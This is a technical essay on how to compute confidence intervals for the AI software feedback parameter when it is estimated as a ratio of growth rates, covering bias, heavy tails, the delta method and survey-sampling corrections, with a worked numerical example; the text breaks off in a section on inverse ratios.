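# Confidence intervals for the AI software feedback parameter when it is computed as a ratio of growth rates

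## What the feedback parameter is and why it is computed as a ratio

The AI software feedback parameter, written r, is the number of times that the efficiency of AI software doubles when the research effort behind it doubles. It comes from the economics of innovation, where Nicholas Bloom and other economists call it the returns to research effort. Software is more efficient when it gets the same result with less computing power ("compute"), so efficiency has doubled if a new training method reaches last year's performance with half the compute. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time research effort doubles, and if r is 0.5, research effort has to double twice for efficiency to double once.

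The feedback parameter, r, is used to forecast what will happen if AI systems, which already do part of the work of AI research, come to do all of it. Better software will then have the same effect as a larger research staff, which will improve the software further, and r determines whether this loop speeds up or slows down. The usual estimate of r is one growth rate divided by another. Both growth rates are uncertain, and calculating a confidence interval for their ratio is much harder than the simple division suggests.

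### The Jones law of motion

The model underneath is one that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software and write it as

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is the level of efficiency and dA/dt is its rate of change, so the left side is the proportional growth rate of efficiency, g_A. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers in the field, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

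The exponent λ measures the returns to adding effort at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make efficiency grow twice as fast. If λ is lower, the extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If λ = 1 and β = 0.8, then after efficiency doubles, the same number of researchers produces growth at 2^(−0.8), or 57%, of the old rate, and it takes 1.74 times as many researchers to maintain that old rate.

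The feedback parameter is r = λ/β, which is 1.25 here. This ratio matches the definition in words because doubling research input multiplies the right side of the law by 2^λ, and growth falls back to its old rate once efficiency A has risen enough for A^β to grow by the same factor. At that point A has grown by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which is r doublings.

The step from exponents to growth rates needs one assumption, balanced growth: efficiency and research inputs both grow at constant exponential rates. Take natural logarithms of both sides of the law:

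ln g_A = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I

Now differentiate with respect to time. Under balanced growth g_A is constant, so the left side becomes zero, and so does the term in θ. The derivative of ln A is g_A, and the derivative of ln I is the growth rate of research inputs, g_R (some papers write g_I). That leaves

0 = −β g_A + λ g_R, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

θ has dropped out, which is convenient, since nobody knows it. The unit of research input has dropped out too: counting researchers in ones or in thousands gives the same growth rate. (Counting the wrong people is another matter.)

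Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach the same ratio without assuming an exact form for the law of motion. The ratio holds exactly under balanced growth and approximately when g_A is roughly constant, which they consider a reasonable benchmark given how steady algorithmic progress has been. In computer chess, however, the shortcut is off by a factor of about three. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define r by doublings of *cumulative* research effort, whereas the law of motion uses current effort. This makes no difference on a balanced path, because the running total of an exponentially growing quantity eventually grows at the same rate as the quantity.

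### Why the threshold is 1

Suppose now that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of compute stays fixed. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the work by Erdil and colleagues, research effort is then the compute stock times its efficiency, I = cA: software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Put this into the law and the growth rate of efficiency becomes

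(1/A) dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if r is above 1 (λ is larger than β), slows down if r is below 1, and stays constant if r is exactly 1. This assumes that cognitive labour alone drives progress, with no separate need for more compute to run experiments.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the mechanism with a toy model. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, after which the same hardware runs two systems. If each further doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months, 4.5 months and so on, and progress slows. If each requires only one and a half times as many, they take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1, and infinitely many doublings take 8 months in total. Infinite progress in 8 months is an artefact of the model, and Eth and Davidson expect r to fall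 as software nears physical limits. In the notation of the Jones law, both cases have λ = 1, and r is 0.63 in the first and 1.71 in the second. The doublings would all take the same time if the number of papers required exactly doubled each time.

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how sharply it does so depends on the gap between λ and β, because each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, that factor is 0.87. Halving both exponents leaves r at 1.25 but raises the factor to 0.93, so progress accelerates more gently. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three subfields of AI research. Each doubling then takes about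 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, provided the exponents stay constant and nothing else slows progress.

The central estimates of r in those three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, close enough to 1 that the uncertainty matters as much as the estimate. An r of 1.25 supports a forecast of acceleration if its interval runs from 1.1 to 1.4, but is inconclusive if the interval runs from 0.5 to 3, because that range includes values below 1.

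### Why researchers divide growth rates

The law's exponents are usually not estimated directly, mostly because there is too little data. The law has three unknowns, λ, β and θ, and Erdil and colleagues say that estimating them takes at least four data points if the model includes even simple noise. Computer chess has far more, and Epoch AI calls such data the exception. Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, measure the gain in playing strength as they update it, which gives 255 observations of efficiency alongside daily records of the testing effort.

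Elsewhere researchers usually have only an average rate of progress over some years. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues use an efficiency doubling time of 9 months between 2012 and 2022. For SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true, they use a doubling time of 2 years between 1997 and 2018. A single average is not enough to fit a curve with three unknowns, but researchers can divide it by the average growth rate of the research input, which in these cases is the number of people publishing papers in the field.

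Longer records do not always help to estimate λ and β separately. Under balanced growth, efficiency and research both grow exponentially, so their logarithms both rise linearly with time. A large λ with a large β then fits the data as well as a small λ with a small β, and a statistical fit can recover only their ratio. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 yearly figures on US productivity and research provide about as much information for separating the two exponents as 3 data points would.

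Erdil and colleagues call the division the naive method and recommend it for back-of-the-envelope work. Its product will be called the ratio estimate here.

The denominator, g_R, is often the less certain of the two growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues define it as an average of the growth rates of human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research, each weighted by its share of spending. They could find no data on compute for running these AI systems, and they do not know the spending shares, so they assume that research effort triples each year. They also take algorithmic efficiency to triple each year, which makes r exactly 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which uses the same law of motion, highlights how hard it is to get good estimates of these returns for frontier AI.

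### From yearly multipliers to growth rates

Papers on algorithmic progress tend to report a multiplier ("2.5 times a year") or a doubling time, but the ratio is computed from growth rates in natural-log units. The growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiplier, so 2.5 times a year is ln 2.5 = 0.92. It also equals ln 2 = 0.693 divided by the doubling time in years, so computer vision's doubling time of 9 months, or 0.75 years, gives 0.693/0.75 = 0.92 as well.

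| Multiplier per year | Growth rate (log units per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 12 months |
| 2.5 | 0.92 | 9.1 months |
| 3 | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
| 10 | 2.30 | 3.6 months |

The last three multipliers are among the estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect. The first two of those cover only pretraining, the long initial phase of training a language model, while the tenfold figure covers all the techniques that go into a model. If research effort triples each year, these three multipliers give ratios of 0.83, 1.0 and 2.1.

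The ratio should be computed from logarithmic growth rates because percentages distort it when growth is fast. If efficiency triples in a year while research doubles, the percentage growth rates are 200% and 100%, which give a ratio of 2. But a tripling is only 1.58 doublings, so the ratio should be ln 3 / ln 2 ≈ 1.58. The error is smaller when growth is slow. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide 28% a year by 7% a year and get about 4, a result they warn readers to treat with particular caution. Using logarithmic growth rates instead gives about 3.6.

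### Standard errors, intervals and coverage

Each growth rate is an estimate from a limited set of models, benchmarks or years, and a different set would have given a somewhat different number. If analysts could collect many such sets and compute the growth rate from each, the standard deviation of the results (roughly, their typical distance from their average) would be the *standard error*. Analysts can't rerun the history of machine learning, so they infer the standard error from the scatter within the one dataset they have.

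Statisticians often assume that estimates would follow a *normal distribution*, the bell-shaped curve. Its centre and standard deviation describe it completely. About 68% of results fall within one standard deviation of the centre, and 95% within 1.96. The assumption is good when an estimate averages over many small, unrelated influences, but it is less safe for a growth rate estimated from a handful of data points.

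A *confidence interval* is a range that a fixed procedure computes from the data. For a single normally distributed estimate, the usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above. *Coverage* is the share of repeated samples in which the procedure's interval contains the true value. The 95% is the procedure's intended coverage and doesn't describe any one interval, which either contains the true value or does not. If a 95% procedure's intervals contain the true value in only 80% of samples, they are too narrow or in the wrong place.

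The last term is the *correlation* of the two estimates, a number between −1 and 1 that describes whether their errors go together. An analyst who studies a few unusually busy years may overstate both the growth of efficiency and the growth of research. Across repeated samples, such errors make the two estimates positively correlated, and they partly cancel in the ratio. Independent errors have a correlation of zero. Assuming independence is a natural starting point when the numerator and denominator come from separate sources, but the assumption may not hold.

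### A worked example

The following figures are invented but realistic in size. Efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year and research inputs by about 2.2. The errors in the two growth rates are normally distributed and independent. The weak variant changes only the standard error of g_R.

| | Main example | Weak variant |
|---|---|---|
| g_A (standard error) | 1.0 (0.25) | 1.0 (0.25) |
| g_R (standard error) | 0.8 (0.20) | 0.8 (0.45) |
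| Ratio estimate of r | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 95% interval for g_R | 0.41 to 1.19 | −0.08 to 1.68 |
| Distance of g_R from zero | 4 standard errors | 1.8 standard errors |

A reader who saw only the ratio estimate could not distinguish the main example from the weak variant. In the main example, the data leave little doubt that research inputs are growing. The weak variant has what statisticians call a weak denominator, one that is not many standard errors from zero. Its interval for g_R includes zero, where the ratio is undefined, and negative values, where research inputs are shrinking while efficiency grows, so r is negative.

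## Why a ratio of two noisy growth rates is biased and heavy-tailed

Suppose the growth rates in the worked example, 1.0 and 0.8, are the true ones, so the true r is 1.25. Over many repeated samples, the ratio estimates would tend to average more than 1.25 even if the estimates of each growth rate were right on average, which makes the ratio a *biased* estimate of r. A few of the ratios would also be enormous, because the estimate of g_R would occasionally be very close to zero. A distribution that produces extremes this readily is *heavy-tailed*.

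### The average ratio is too high

Suppose the analyst knows that g_A is exactly 1.0, while the true g_R is 0.8 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.2. If the estimate is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.0, it is correct on average. But the ratio g_A/g_R is then either 1.67 or 1.00, which average 1.33, above the true ratio of 1.25. The average is too high because underestimating g_R by 0.2 raises the ratio by 0.42, while overestimating it by 0.2 lowers the ratio by only 0.25.

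The bias comes from Jensen's inequality. If a curve bends upwards, as 1/x does for positive x, the average of its values is at least as large as its value at the average x. Guillot (2017) applies this inequality to ratios like this one in *Confidence interval for a ratio of parameters*. If the errors in g_A and g_R are independent, the average ratio is the average estimate of g_A times the average of 1/g_R, which Jensen's inequality makes too large. Errors in the numerator add no bias of their own, because the ratio is linear in g_A.

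A short expansion gives the size of the bias. Write the two estimates as g_A(1 + a) and g_R(1 + e), where a and e are proportional errors that average zero. The ratio estimate is then r(1 + a)/(1 + e), and 1/(1 + e) = 1 − e + e² − … Multiply out, drop everything beyond squares and products of two errors, and take the average:

mean of the ratio ≈ r × (1 + s_R²/g_R² − cov/(g_A g_R))

Here s_R is the standard error of the estimated g_R, and cov is the covariance of the two estimates, which equals their correlation times both standard errors. The fraction s_R/g_R is the denominator's *coefficient of variation*, its standard error as a share of its size. In the main example, this fraction is 0.25 and the errors are independent, so the covariance is zero. The mean is therefore about 1.25 × 1.0625 = 1.33, a bias of about 0.08.

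Positively correlated errors reduce the bias. With a correlation of 0.5, the mean ratio falls to about 1.29. With a correlation of 1, the bias disappears in the main example because the two estimates would then always be wrong by the same percentage. The bias can be negative if the numerator is proportionally noisier than the denominator and the correlation is strong enough.

Guillot also derives an exact result for one case. If the two estimates are independent and lognormal (their logarithms follow a normal curve, so the estimates are always positive), the ratio is too high on average by a factor of exp(σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the denominator. If the denominator's coefficient of variation is 0.25, that factor is 1.0625, the same as in the expansion.

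### But half the estimates are too low

The average is too high because the overestimates are larger than the underestimates, not because they are more common. As long as the estimate of g_R is positive, the ratio is below r exactly when the estimated g_A minus r times the estimated g_R is negative. That difference is normally distributed with mean g_A − r g_R = 0, so it is negative half the time. The ratio estimate is then *median-unbiased*, meaning its median equals the true value.

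Marsaglia (2006), in *Ratios of Normal Variables*, gives the whole distribution on the assumption that the denominator is always positive. The probability that the ratio is below some value t is

Φ( (t g_R − g_A) / √(s_A² − 2t cov + t² s_R²) )

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. At t = r this is Φ(0), or one half.

In the main example, g_R is four standard errors from zero, so only about 1 in 32,000 estimates of g_R is negative, and the median ratio is 1.25 to several decimal places. In the weak variant, about 1 in 27 estimates of g_R is negative. Nearly all of these give a negative ratio, so about 54% of the ratios are below 1.25 and the median is 1.18.

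How much the bias matters depends on what the estimate is for. The inverse ratio, 1/r, is the number of research doublings needed for one doubling of efficiency. Its true value is 0.8, but by the same expansion its estimates average about 0.85. The same data therefore overstate both r and 1/r on average. The median avoids this problem. In the main example, it is 1.25 for r and 0.8 for 1/r. It is also closer to what forecasters want to know. If r were exactly 1 and the denominator were large relative to its noise, half of all samples would give an estimate above 1, so the bias would not make analysts more likely to conclude that progress accelerates than that it slows.

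### Why the mean does not exist

The expansion has a worse defect than being approximate. If the estimate of g_R follows a normal distribution, the ratio has no mean.

The normal curve for the estimate of g_R has a positive height at zero, f(0), so the chance that the estimate lands between zero and a small distance d above it is about f(0) × d. With a numerator of 1.0, the ratio exceeds 100 when the estimate is between 0 and 0.01, and exceeds 200 when it is between 0 and 0.005, which is about half as likely. Each further doubling of the threshold roughly halves the chance of exceeding it. Ratios between 100 and 200 therefore add about as much to the mean as ratios between 200 and 400, or between 400 and 800, and so on without end, so the total is infinite. Estimates just below zero add an infinite negative total, and the mean is undefined because the two infinities do not cancel. The variance,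 which depends on the squares of the ratios, does not exist either.

Daly, Hess and Train (2012), in *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models*, prove more generally that the mean of 1/x exists only if the density of x falls to zero fast enough as x approaches zero. Any distribution with positive density at zero fails this condition, including the normal distribution and the uniform distribution on the range from 0 to 1. Their paper is about transport economics, where researchers estimate what travellers would pay to save an hour by dividing a coefficient for travel time by a coefficient for cost.

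Dropping negative estimates of g_R, on the grounds that AI research has not been shrinking, does not give the ratio a finite mean. A normal curve cut off at zero still has positive height just above zero, so the positive part of the integral for the mean is still infinite, and the mean goes from undefined to infinite. The mean is finite if the curve is instead cut off at some number above zero, or replaced with a lognormal, whose density falls to zero faster than any power of g_R as g_R approaches zero. Both choices assume that g_R is almost never close to zero, and the mean is finite because of that assumption.

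The figure of 1.33 describes the bulk of the ratios well. If the analyst discards every sample in which the estimate of g_R is below 0.2, about 1 in 740, the remaining ratios in the main example average 1.34. Problems arise only when the analyst adds more terms to the expansion. If c is the coefficient of variation, the next terms are 3c⁴, 15c⁶, 105c⁸ and so on. In the main example, the corrections shrink up to the eighth and then grow without limit. In the weak variant, the first three corrections are 0.32, 0.30 and 0.48, so there is no good point at which to truncate the expansion.

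Survey statisticians have met the same difficulty. David and Sukhatme (1974), in *On the bias and mean square error of the ratio estimator*, point out that the usual derivation relies on a condition that every possible sample must satisfy, which is seldom realistic. They still justify the usual approximations by bounding their errors. Peng (2008), in *The first negative moment in the sense of the Cauchy principal value*, instead redefines the mean. The *principal value* leaves out a small interval centered on zero and then lets the interval shrink, so that the positive and negative infinities cancel. This gives 1.35 for the main example, but an average of simulated ratios does not converge to that value.

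### The ratio-of-normals distribution

The extreme case is a ratio of two independent estimates that are pure noise centred on zero. If their standard errors are equal, the ratio t follows the standard *Cauchy distribution*, whose density, 1/(π(1 + t²)), looks like a normal curve with fatter tails. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that the average of many independent Cauchy draws has the same distribution as a single draw, so averaging more draws does not make the result more precise. The average of |t|^p is finite only for powers p below 1, so the average of √|t| is finite but the average of |t| is not. *The distribution of the ratio of products* (2026) extends this property to a wider family of ratios.

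Growth rates are not centred on zero, so r needs the general case, which Robert Geary studied in 1930, George Marsaglia in 1965 and David Hinkley in 1969. Marsaglia came to it from medicine, where he was estimating the lifespan of red blood cells. He shows that any ratio of two normal variables can be put, by shifting and rescaling it, into the form (a + x)/(b + y), where x and y are independent standard normal variables. If the two estimates are independent, a and b are simply the distances of the numerator and the denominator from zero, in standard errors. The main example is 1.25 × (4 + x)/(4 + y), and the weak variant is 0.56 × (4 + x)/(1.78 + y). The density of (a + x)/(b + y) at t is

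[e^(−(a² + b²)/2) / (π(1 + t²))] × [1 + q e^(q²/2) ∫₀^q e^(−u²/2) du], with q = (b + at)/√(1 + t²)

The Cauchy density, 1/(π(1 + t²)), is a factor of this expression for all a and b. Far from the centre, q approaches a constant, so the tails always have the Cauchy shape. Moving the denominator away from zero makes the tails much thinner, roughly in proportion to e^(−b²/2), but never makes them normal.

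The middle of the distribution can look nearly normal. Its shape depends largely on the denominator's coefficient of variation, according to work by Eloísa Díaz-Francés and Francisco Rubio cited in *The Quotient of Normal Random Variables* (2018), a paper on extreme movements in asset prices. The distribution can have one peak or two, and it can be lopsided or nearly normal. *Novel computational approaches for ratio distributions with an application to Hake's ratio* (2024) reports that a normal curve closely fits data on Hake's ratio, which education researchers use to measure how much students have learned, even though the ratio in theory has no finite moments.

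Galeone and Pollastri find that the normal approximation is generally unsatisfactory for a ratio of two means because it ignores the skew. The main example supports them. By Marsaglia's rule of thumb, the ratio is close to normal if b is above 4 and a is below about 2.26, but in the example both are 4, so a is too high. One ratio in ten is below 0.78 and one in ten is above 2.01. The upper point is 0.76 from the true value, while the lower point is only 0.47 from it.

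### How often the extremes occur

A simple rule gives the probability of an extreme ratio. For the ratio to exceed a large number x in size, the estimate of g_R has to fall within |g_A|/x of zero, on either side. That is a strip of width 2|g_A|/x, over which the density is close to f(0). If the errors are independent, averaging over the possible estimates of g_A gives

P(|ratio| > x) ≈ 2 f(0) E|g_A| / x

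where E|g_A| is the average size of the estimated g_A, about 1.0 here. The height f(0) is 0.00067 in the main example and 0.183 in the weak variant. That is a difference of more than 270 times, although the standard error of g_R is only 2.25 times as large.

| | Main example | Weak variant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of g_R is negative | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 27 |
| Median ratio | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| Middle 80% of ratios | 0.78 to 2.01 | 0.57 to 3.31 |
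| Ratio beyond 10 in size | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 27 |
| Ratio beyond 100 in size | 1 in 75,000 | 1 in 270 |

By the same rule, the largest of n simulated ratios in the weak variant is typically around 0.37n in size, so it moves their average by about 0.37 whether n is a thousand or a billion. In the main example, the largest ratio moves the average by about 0.001.

Daly and colleagues ran a simulation that comes close to the weak variant. Their cost coefficient was 1.67 standard deviations from zero, and dividing the average coefficients gives a value of travel time of £6 an hour. They drew ten million ratios, computed the average, and repeated this ten times. The ten averages had a mean of 1.88 and a standard deviation of 6.57. Ten million draws did not determine even the first digit of the average, and no larger number would have.

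Simulation does not always reveal the problem so clearly. When Daly and colleagues used a triangular distribution that starts at zero, the variance of the ratio was still infinite, but the simulated variances averaged 252. An analyst who ran the simulation once would have had no reason to suspect that the true variance was infinite.

With a strong denominator, then, the missing mean is a formality. An analyst can quote 1.33 as the average of the ratios in the main example and will almost certainly never meet a sample that contradicts it. In the weak variant it is a practical problem, since any average or standard deviation of simulated ratios depends on a handful of extreme draws. (It does happen: one published fit for AI software has an infinite bootstrap standard error, which comes from re-estimating r on resampled data.)

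### Averaging yearly ratios makes it worse

An analyst with several years of data can average each growth rate and then divide, or compute a ratio for each year and average the ratios. The two methods can give different results. Suppose efficiency grows at 1.0 every year for three years while research inputs grow at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. The ratio of the average growth rates is 1.0/0.8 = 1.25. The yearly ratios are 2.5, 1.25 and 0.83, which average 1.53.

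Averaging first is better because it reduces the noise in the denominator before the division magnifies it. A slow year like the first, with growth of 0.4, barely changes the average of g_R but contributes more than half of the sum of the yearly ratios. If that year's growth had been 0.04, the average of the yearly ratios would have been 9.0, and the ratio of averages would have been 1.47.

Franz calls the average of individual ratios the *index method*. Almost all of the psychology and neuroscience studies he collected used it. In his simulations, its estimates were biased and varied much more than those from the ratio of averages. More data made its confidence intervals less reliable, because they narrowed around the wrong value. Trimming the most extreme quarter of the data reduced the scatter but left the bias.

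Franz accepts the index method if the denominator stays well away from zero and the numerator is noisier when the denominator is larger. It is hard to see why AI data would meet these conditions. Also, r equals g_A/g_R only under balanced growth, so a year in which research inputs surge and efficiency has not yet responded provides very little information about r. The ratio for that year should not count as a separate estimate.

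### Bias corrections from survey sampling

Survey statisticians constantly estimate ratios, such as spending per household, from samples, so they have studied the bias of these estimates for decades and have several corrections for it.

The *jackknife* leaves out one observation at a time, recomputes the ratio, and uses the change to estimate the bias. In the three-year example, the leave-one-out ratios are 1.0, 1.25 and 1.67. They average 1.31, which is 0.06 more than the three-year ratio of 1.25. Bias is roughly inversely proportional to the number of observations, so the jackknife extrapolates to an unlimited number of years, which gives 3 × 1.25 − 2 × 1.31 = 1.14.

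H. O. Hartley and A. Ross proposed an estimator in 1954 that is exactly unbiased for simple random samples. It starts from the average of the individual ratios (1.53 in the example) and subtracts an estimate of that average's bias. This requires the true mean of the denominator, which a survey statistician may know from a census. Here that mean is the true g_R, and an analyst who knew it would divide by it directly and have no bias to remove.

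The corrections of E. M. L. Beale and Myint Tin use the expansion directly. Beale multiplies the ratio by (1 + cov/(g_A g_R)) / (1 + s_R²/g_R²), and Tin multiplies it by 1 + cov/(g_A g_R) − s_R²/g_R². Both use estimates in place of the true values. With the estimates from the main example, Beale's correction lowers the ratio from 1.25 to 1.18 and Tin's lowers it to 1.17.

The bias matters little when the denominator is large relative to its standard error, because the bias is then much smaller than the noise. In the main example, the bias is 0.08 and the standard error of the ratio is about 0.44. A 95% interval that is off-centre by that much but otherwise accurate still covers the true value 94.6% of the time. The root-mean-square error, again for the bulk of the ratios, is about 0.449 with the bias and 0.442 without it. Franz, drawing on earlier work, reports that the corrections of Beale,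 Tin and others do little better in practice than the plain ratio.

A second result of Hartley and Ross shows why the bias must be small here. The ratio times the estimated g_R equals the estimated g_A by construction. Taking averages of both sides shows that the bias equals minus the covariance between the ratio and the estimated g_R, divided by g_R. The size of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the size of the bias, measured in standard errors of the ratio, can't exceed the denominator's coefficient of variation. In the main example, the limit is 0.25 standard errors and the actual bias is 0.18. *A new bias reducing modification of the finite population ratio estimator* cites William Cochran's rule that the bias is small relative to the standard error if the coefficient of variation is below 0.1.

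Bias becomes a serious problem when someone averages many ratios, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. *On the absolute bias ratio of ratio estimators* (Meng, 1993) extends the Hartley–Ross limit to surveys that compute a separate ratio for each stratum, or subgroup, of a population. The limit becomes the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients of variation, so it rises with the number of strata. For independent estimates like the one in the main example, the bias of an average of 32 would equal its standard error. An average over three subfields of AI would have a bias of about 0.3 standard errors, which is still tolerable.

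In the weak variant the bias is large enough to be worth removing, but the corrections no longer agree. The plain ratio is 1.25, Beale's version is 0.95 and Tin's is 0.85, so both corrections move the estimate below the threshold of 1. As the estimate of g_R shrinks towards zero, Tin's version falls towards minus infinity faster than the plain ratio rises towards plus infinity. Beale's version stays bounded, but with g_A estimated at 1.0 and a standard error of 0.45 on g_R, it can't exceed 1.11 whatever the estimate of g_R. It can therefore reach the true value of 1.25 only if the estimate of g_A is too high.

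The bias can be removed exactly if the true g_R is certain to be positive. For a normally distributed estimate of g_R, a formula that Vassily Voinov published in 1985 then gives an unbiased estimate of 1/g_R. It replaces 1/g_R with the upper tail probability of the standard normal curve at g_R/s_R, divided by the product of s_R and the curve's height at that point. This quantity stays finite when the estimated g_R is zero, so its mean exists. Bhagwat and Marchand (2025), in *Unbiased estimation for the inverse of the natural parameter*, extend the formula to ratios and prove that no unbiased estimator of 1/g_R exists if the true g_R could have either sign. The extended formula gives 1.18 in the main example and 1.02 in the weak variant. But when the estimate of g_R is negative, the formula returns a positive number that grows extremely fast as the estimate falls, and the formula's mean squared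 error is infinite.

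## The case for the delta method: one standard error for the ratio

The delta method treats the ratio as a straight-line function of the two growth rates near their estimates. A straight-line function of normally distributed estimates is also normally distributed, so the ratio gets an ordinary standard error, and its 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Lye and Hirschberg, in *Ratios of Parameters*, prefer Fieller's method but call the delta method the standard approach. Most statistical software offers the delta method.

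The delta method needs only the two growth rates, their standard errors and, if the errors are correlated, their covariance. This suits r because an analyst often takes g_A from one paper and g_R from another and has neither dataset. Guillot, who similarly takes toxicity figures from published papers, concludes that only the delta method and Fieller's method can always be used.

### Deriving the standard error

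As in the calculation of the bias, the ratio estimate is r(1 + a)/(1 + e), where a and e are the proportional errors in g_A and g_R. If the errors are small, 1/(1 + e) is close to 1 − e and the product of a and e is negligible, so

ratio estimate ≈ r(1 + a − e)

The proportional error of the ratio is therefore the numerator's proportional error minus the denominator's. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. Here the variances are s_A²/g_A² and s_R²/g_R², and the covariance is cov/(g_A g_R). Multiplying by r² gives

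Var(r) ≈ r² (s_A²/g_A² + s_R²/g_R² − 2cov/(g_A g_R))

The standard error is the square root of the variance, calculated with the estimates in place of the unknown true values. *Comparison of the likelihood ratios of two diagnostic tests* (2024) gives the same formula for a ratio used in medicine.

In the main example, each growth rate has a standard error of 25% of its size, and the errors are independent. The ratio is 1.25, and its standard error is √(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 35% of that, or 0.44, which gives a 95% interval of 0.38 to 2.12. In the weak variant, the standard error is 0.77 and the interval is −0.26 to 2.76.

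A correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the numerator and denominator narrows the main example's interval to 0.64–1.86, and a correlation of −0.5 widens it to 0.19–2.31. *Re examining confidence intervals for ratios of parameters* (Ratsimalahelo, 2024) reports Hirschberg and Lye's finding that the delta and Fieller intervals can be very similar, even with a noisy denominator, if the correlation has the same sign as the ratio, but that the delta method does worse if the signs differ and the denominator is noisy.

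The ratio itself has no standard deviation, so 0.44 is the standard deviation of its straight-line approximation. This is why the delta method always gives a finite interval, unless the estimated g_R is exactly zero.

### A number that others can reuse

The formula also splits the variance of the estimate between the two growth rates. In the main example, each contributes half. In the weak variant, g_R contributes 84%, so knowing g_A exactly would reduce the standard error only from 0.77 to 0.70. A better estimate of r would therefore have to come mainly from better measurement of research inputs.

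A single standard error is also easy to carry into another calculation. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, calculates the exponent β in the law of motion by dividing an assumed λ of 0.4 by an r of 1.25, which comes from the work of Erdil and colleagues. This gives β = 0.32, and *GATE* then allows for about a factor of ten of uncertainty. If the 1.25 had come with the main example's standard error of 35%, β would also have a standard error of 35%, or 0.11, with λ held fixed.

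When Erdil and colleagues fit the law of motion to US productivity data, they compute standard errors for λ and β directly from the fit but state that only the bootstrap can provide one for r. The delta method would give one from the same fit, given the covariance of λ and β. That standard error may be unreliable, though, because their estimate of β is only about two standard errors from zero.

### How accurate it is

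The delta method works well when the denominator is many standard errors from zero. *The Delta-Method and Influence Function in Medical Statistics* (2022) simulates 1,000 observations of two quantities with true means of 3 and 4, so the true ratio is 0.75. The denominator is about 90 standard errors from zero, and the delta-method interval for the ratio is 0.734 to 0.775.

Growth rates of AI research are much noisier than that, so the simulations in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018) are a better guide. Deng, Knoblich and Lu work at Microsoft, which uses the delta method daily to analyse online experiments. They tested the method on 10,000 simulated datasets for each of several designs. In the two designs closest to the main example, each group has 20 observations and the denominator is about 4.5 standard errors from zero. The delta intervals covered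 the true value 93.2% of the time for count data and 94.0% for yes-or-no data. Fieller's intervals covered it 94.0% of the time for count data and 95.4% for yes-or-no data. With 200 observations, the coverage of both methods was within 0.3 percentage points of 95%.

The result is similar in the worked example, where the delta interval covers r in about 94% of samples if the example's growth rates are the true ones and the standard errors are known. Coverage drops to about 89% in the weak variant. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) also warns that intervals of this kind may need very large samples to reach their intended coverage when the denominator is small.

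### Symmetry forced on a skewed quantity

The main objection is that the interval is symmetric around the estimate, while the ratio's distribution is skewed. The delta method approximates the ratio with a straight line in g_R, which is accurate only near the estimate. If g_R were 0.4, two standard errors below its estimate of 0.8, the line would give a ratio of 1.88, but the true ratio would be 2.5. If g_R were 1.2, the line would give 0.63 instead of 0.83. The line is too low on both sides, so the interval reaches too far down and not far enough up.

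A normal curve with a standard error of 0.44 puts 2.5% of ratios below 0.38 and 2.5% above 2.12. In the actual distribution, 0.4% are below 0.38 and 7.9% are above 2.12.

The 94% coverage figure does not show this problem, which is that when the interval misses, it almost always lies entirely below the true r. This happens because the standard error tends to increase with the estimated ratio. Suppose the estimates are 0.6 for g_A and 1.05 for g_R. The ratio is 0.57 and the interval is 0.06 to 1.08, which misses the true value of 1.25. Errors of the same size in the opposite directions give estimates of 1.4 and 0.55, a ratio of 2.55 and an interval of 0.52 to 4.57, which includes 1.25.

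This also makes it counterproductive to correct for bias by subtracting the estimated bias from the ratio, because doing so moves the interval further down and lowers coverage in the main example to about 93%. The correction that Deng and colleagues recommend instead adds the estimated bias to the ratio, which makes the estimate more biased but raises coverage in that example to about 95%.

A more direct fix uses an Edgeworth expansion to replace the 1.96 with values adjusted for skewness. Ratsimalahelo recommends this for skewed data, but in the count-data test by Deng and colleagues it raised coverage only from 93.2% to 93.4%. It also requires the skewness of the original observations, which published summaries seldom include.

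### The answer depends on which way up the ratio is

Some economists prefer the inverse ratio, g_R/g_A, which contains the same information as r. For the US economy, Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors set λ to 1 and report a β, equal to 1/r, of about 3.1. Erdil and colleagues invert this to get an r of about 0.32.

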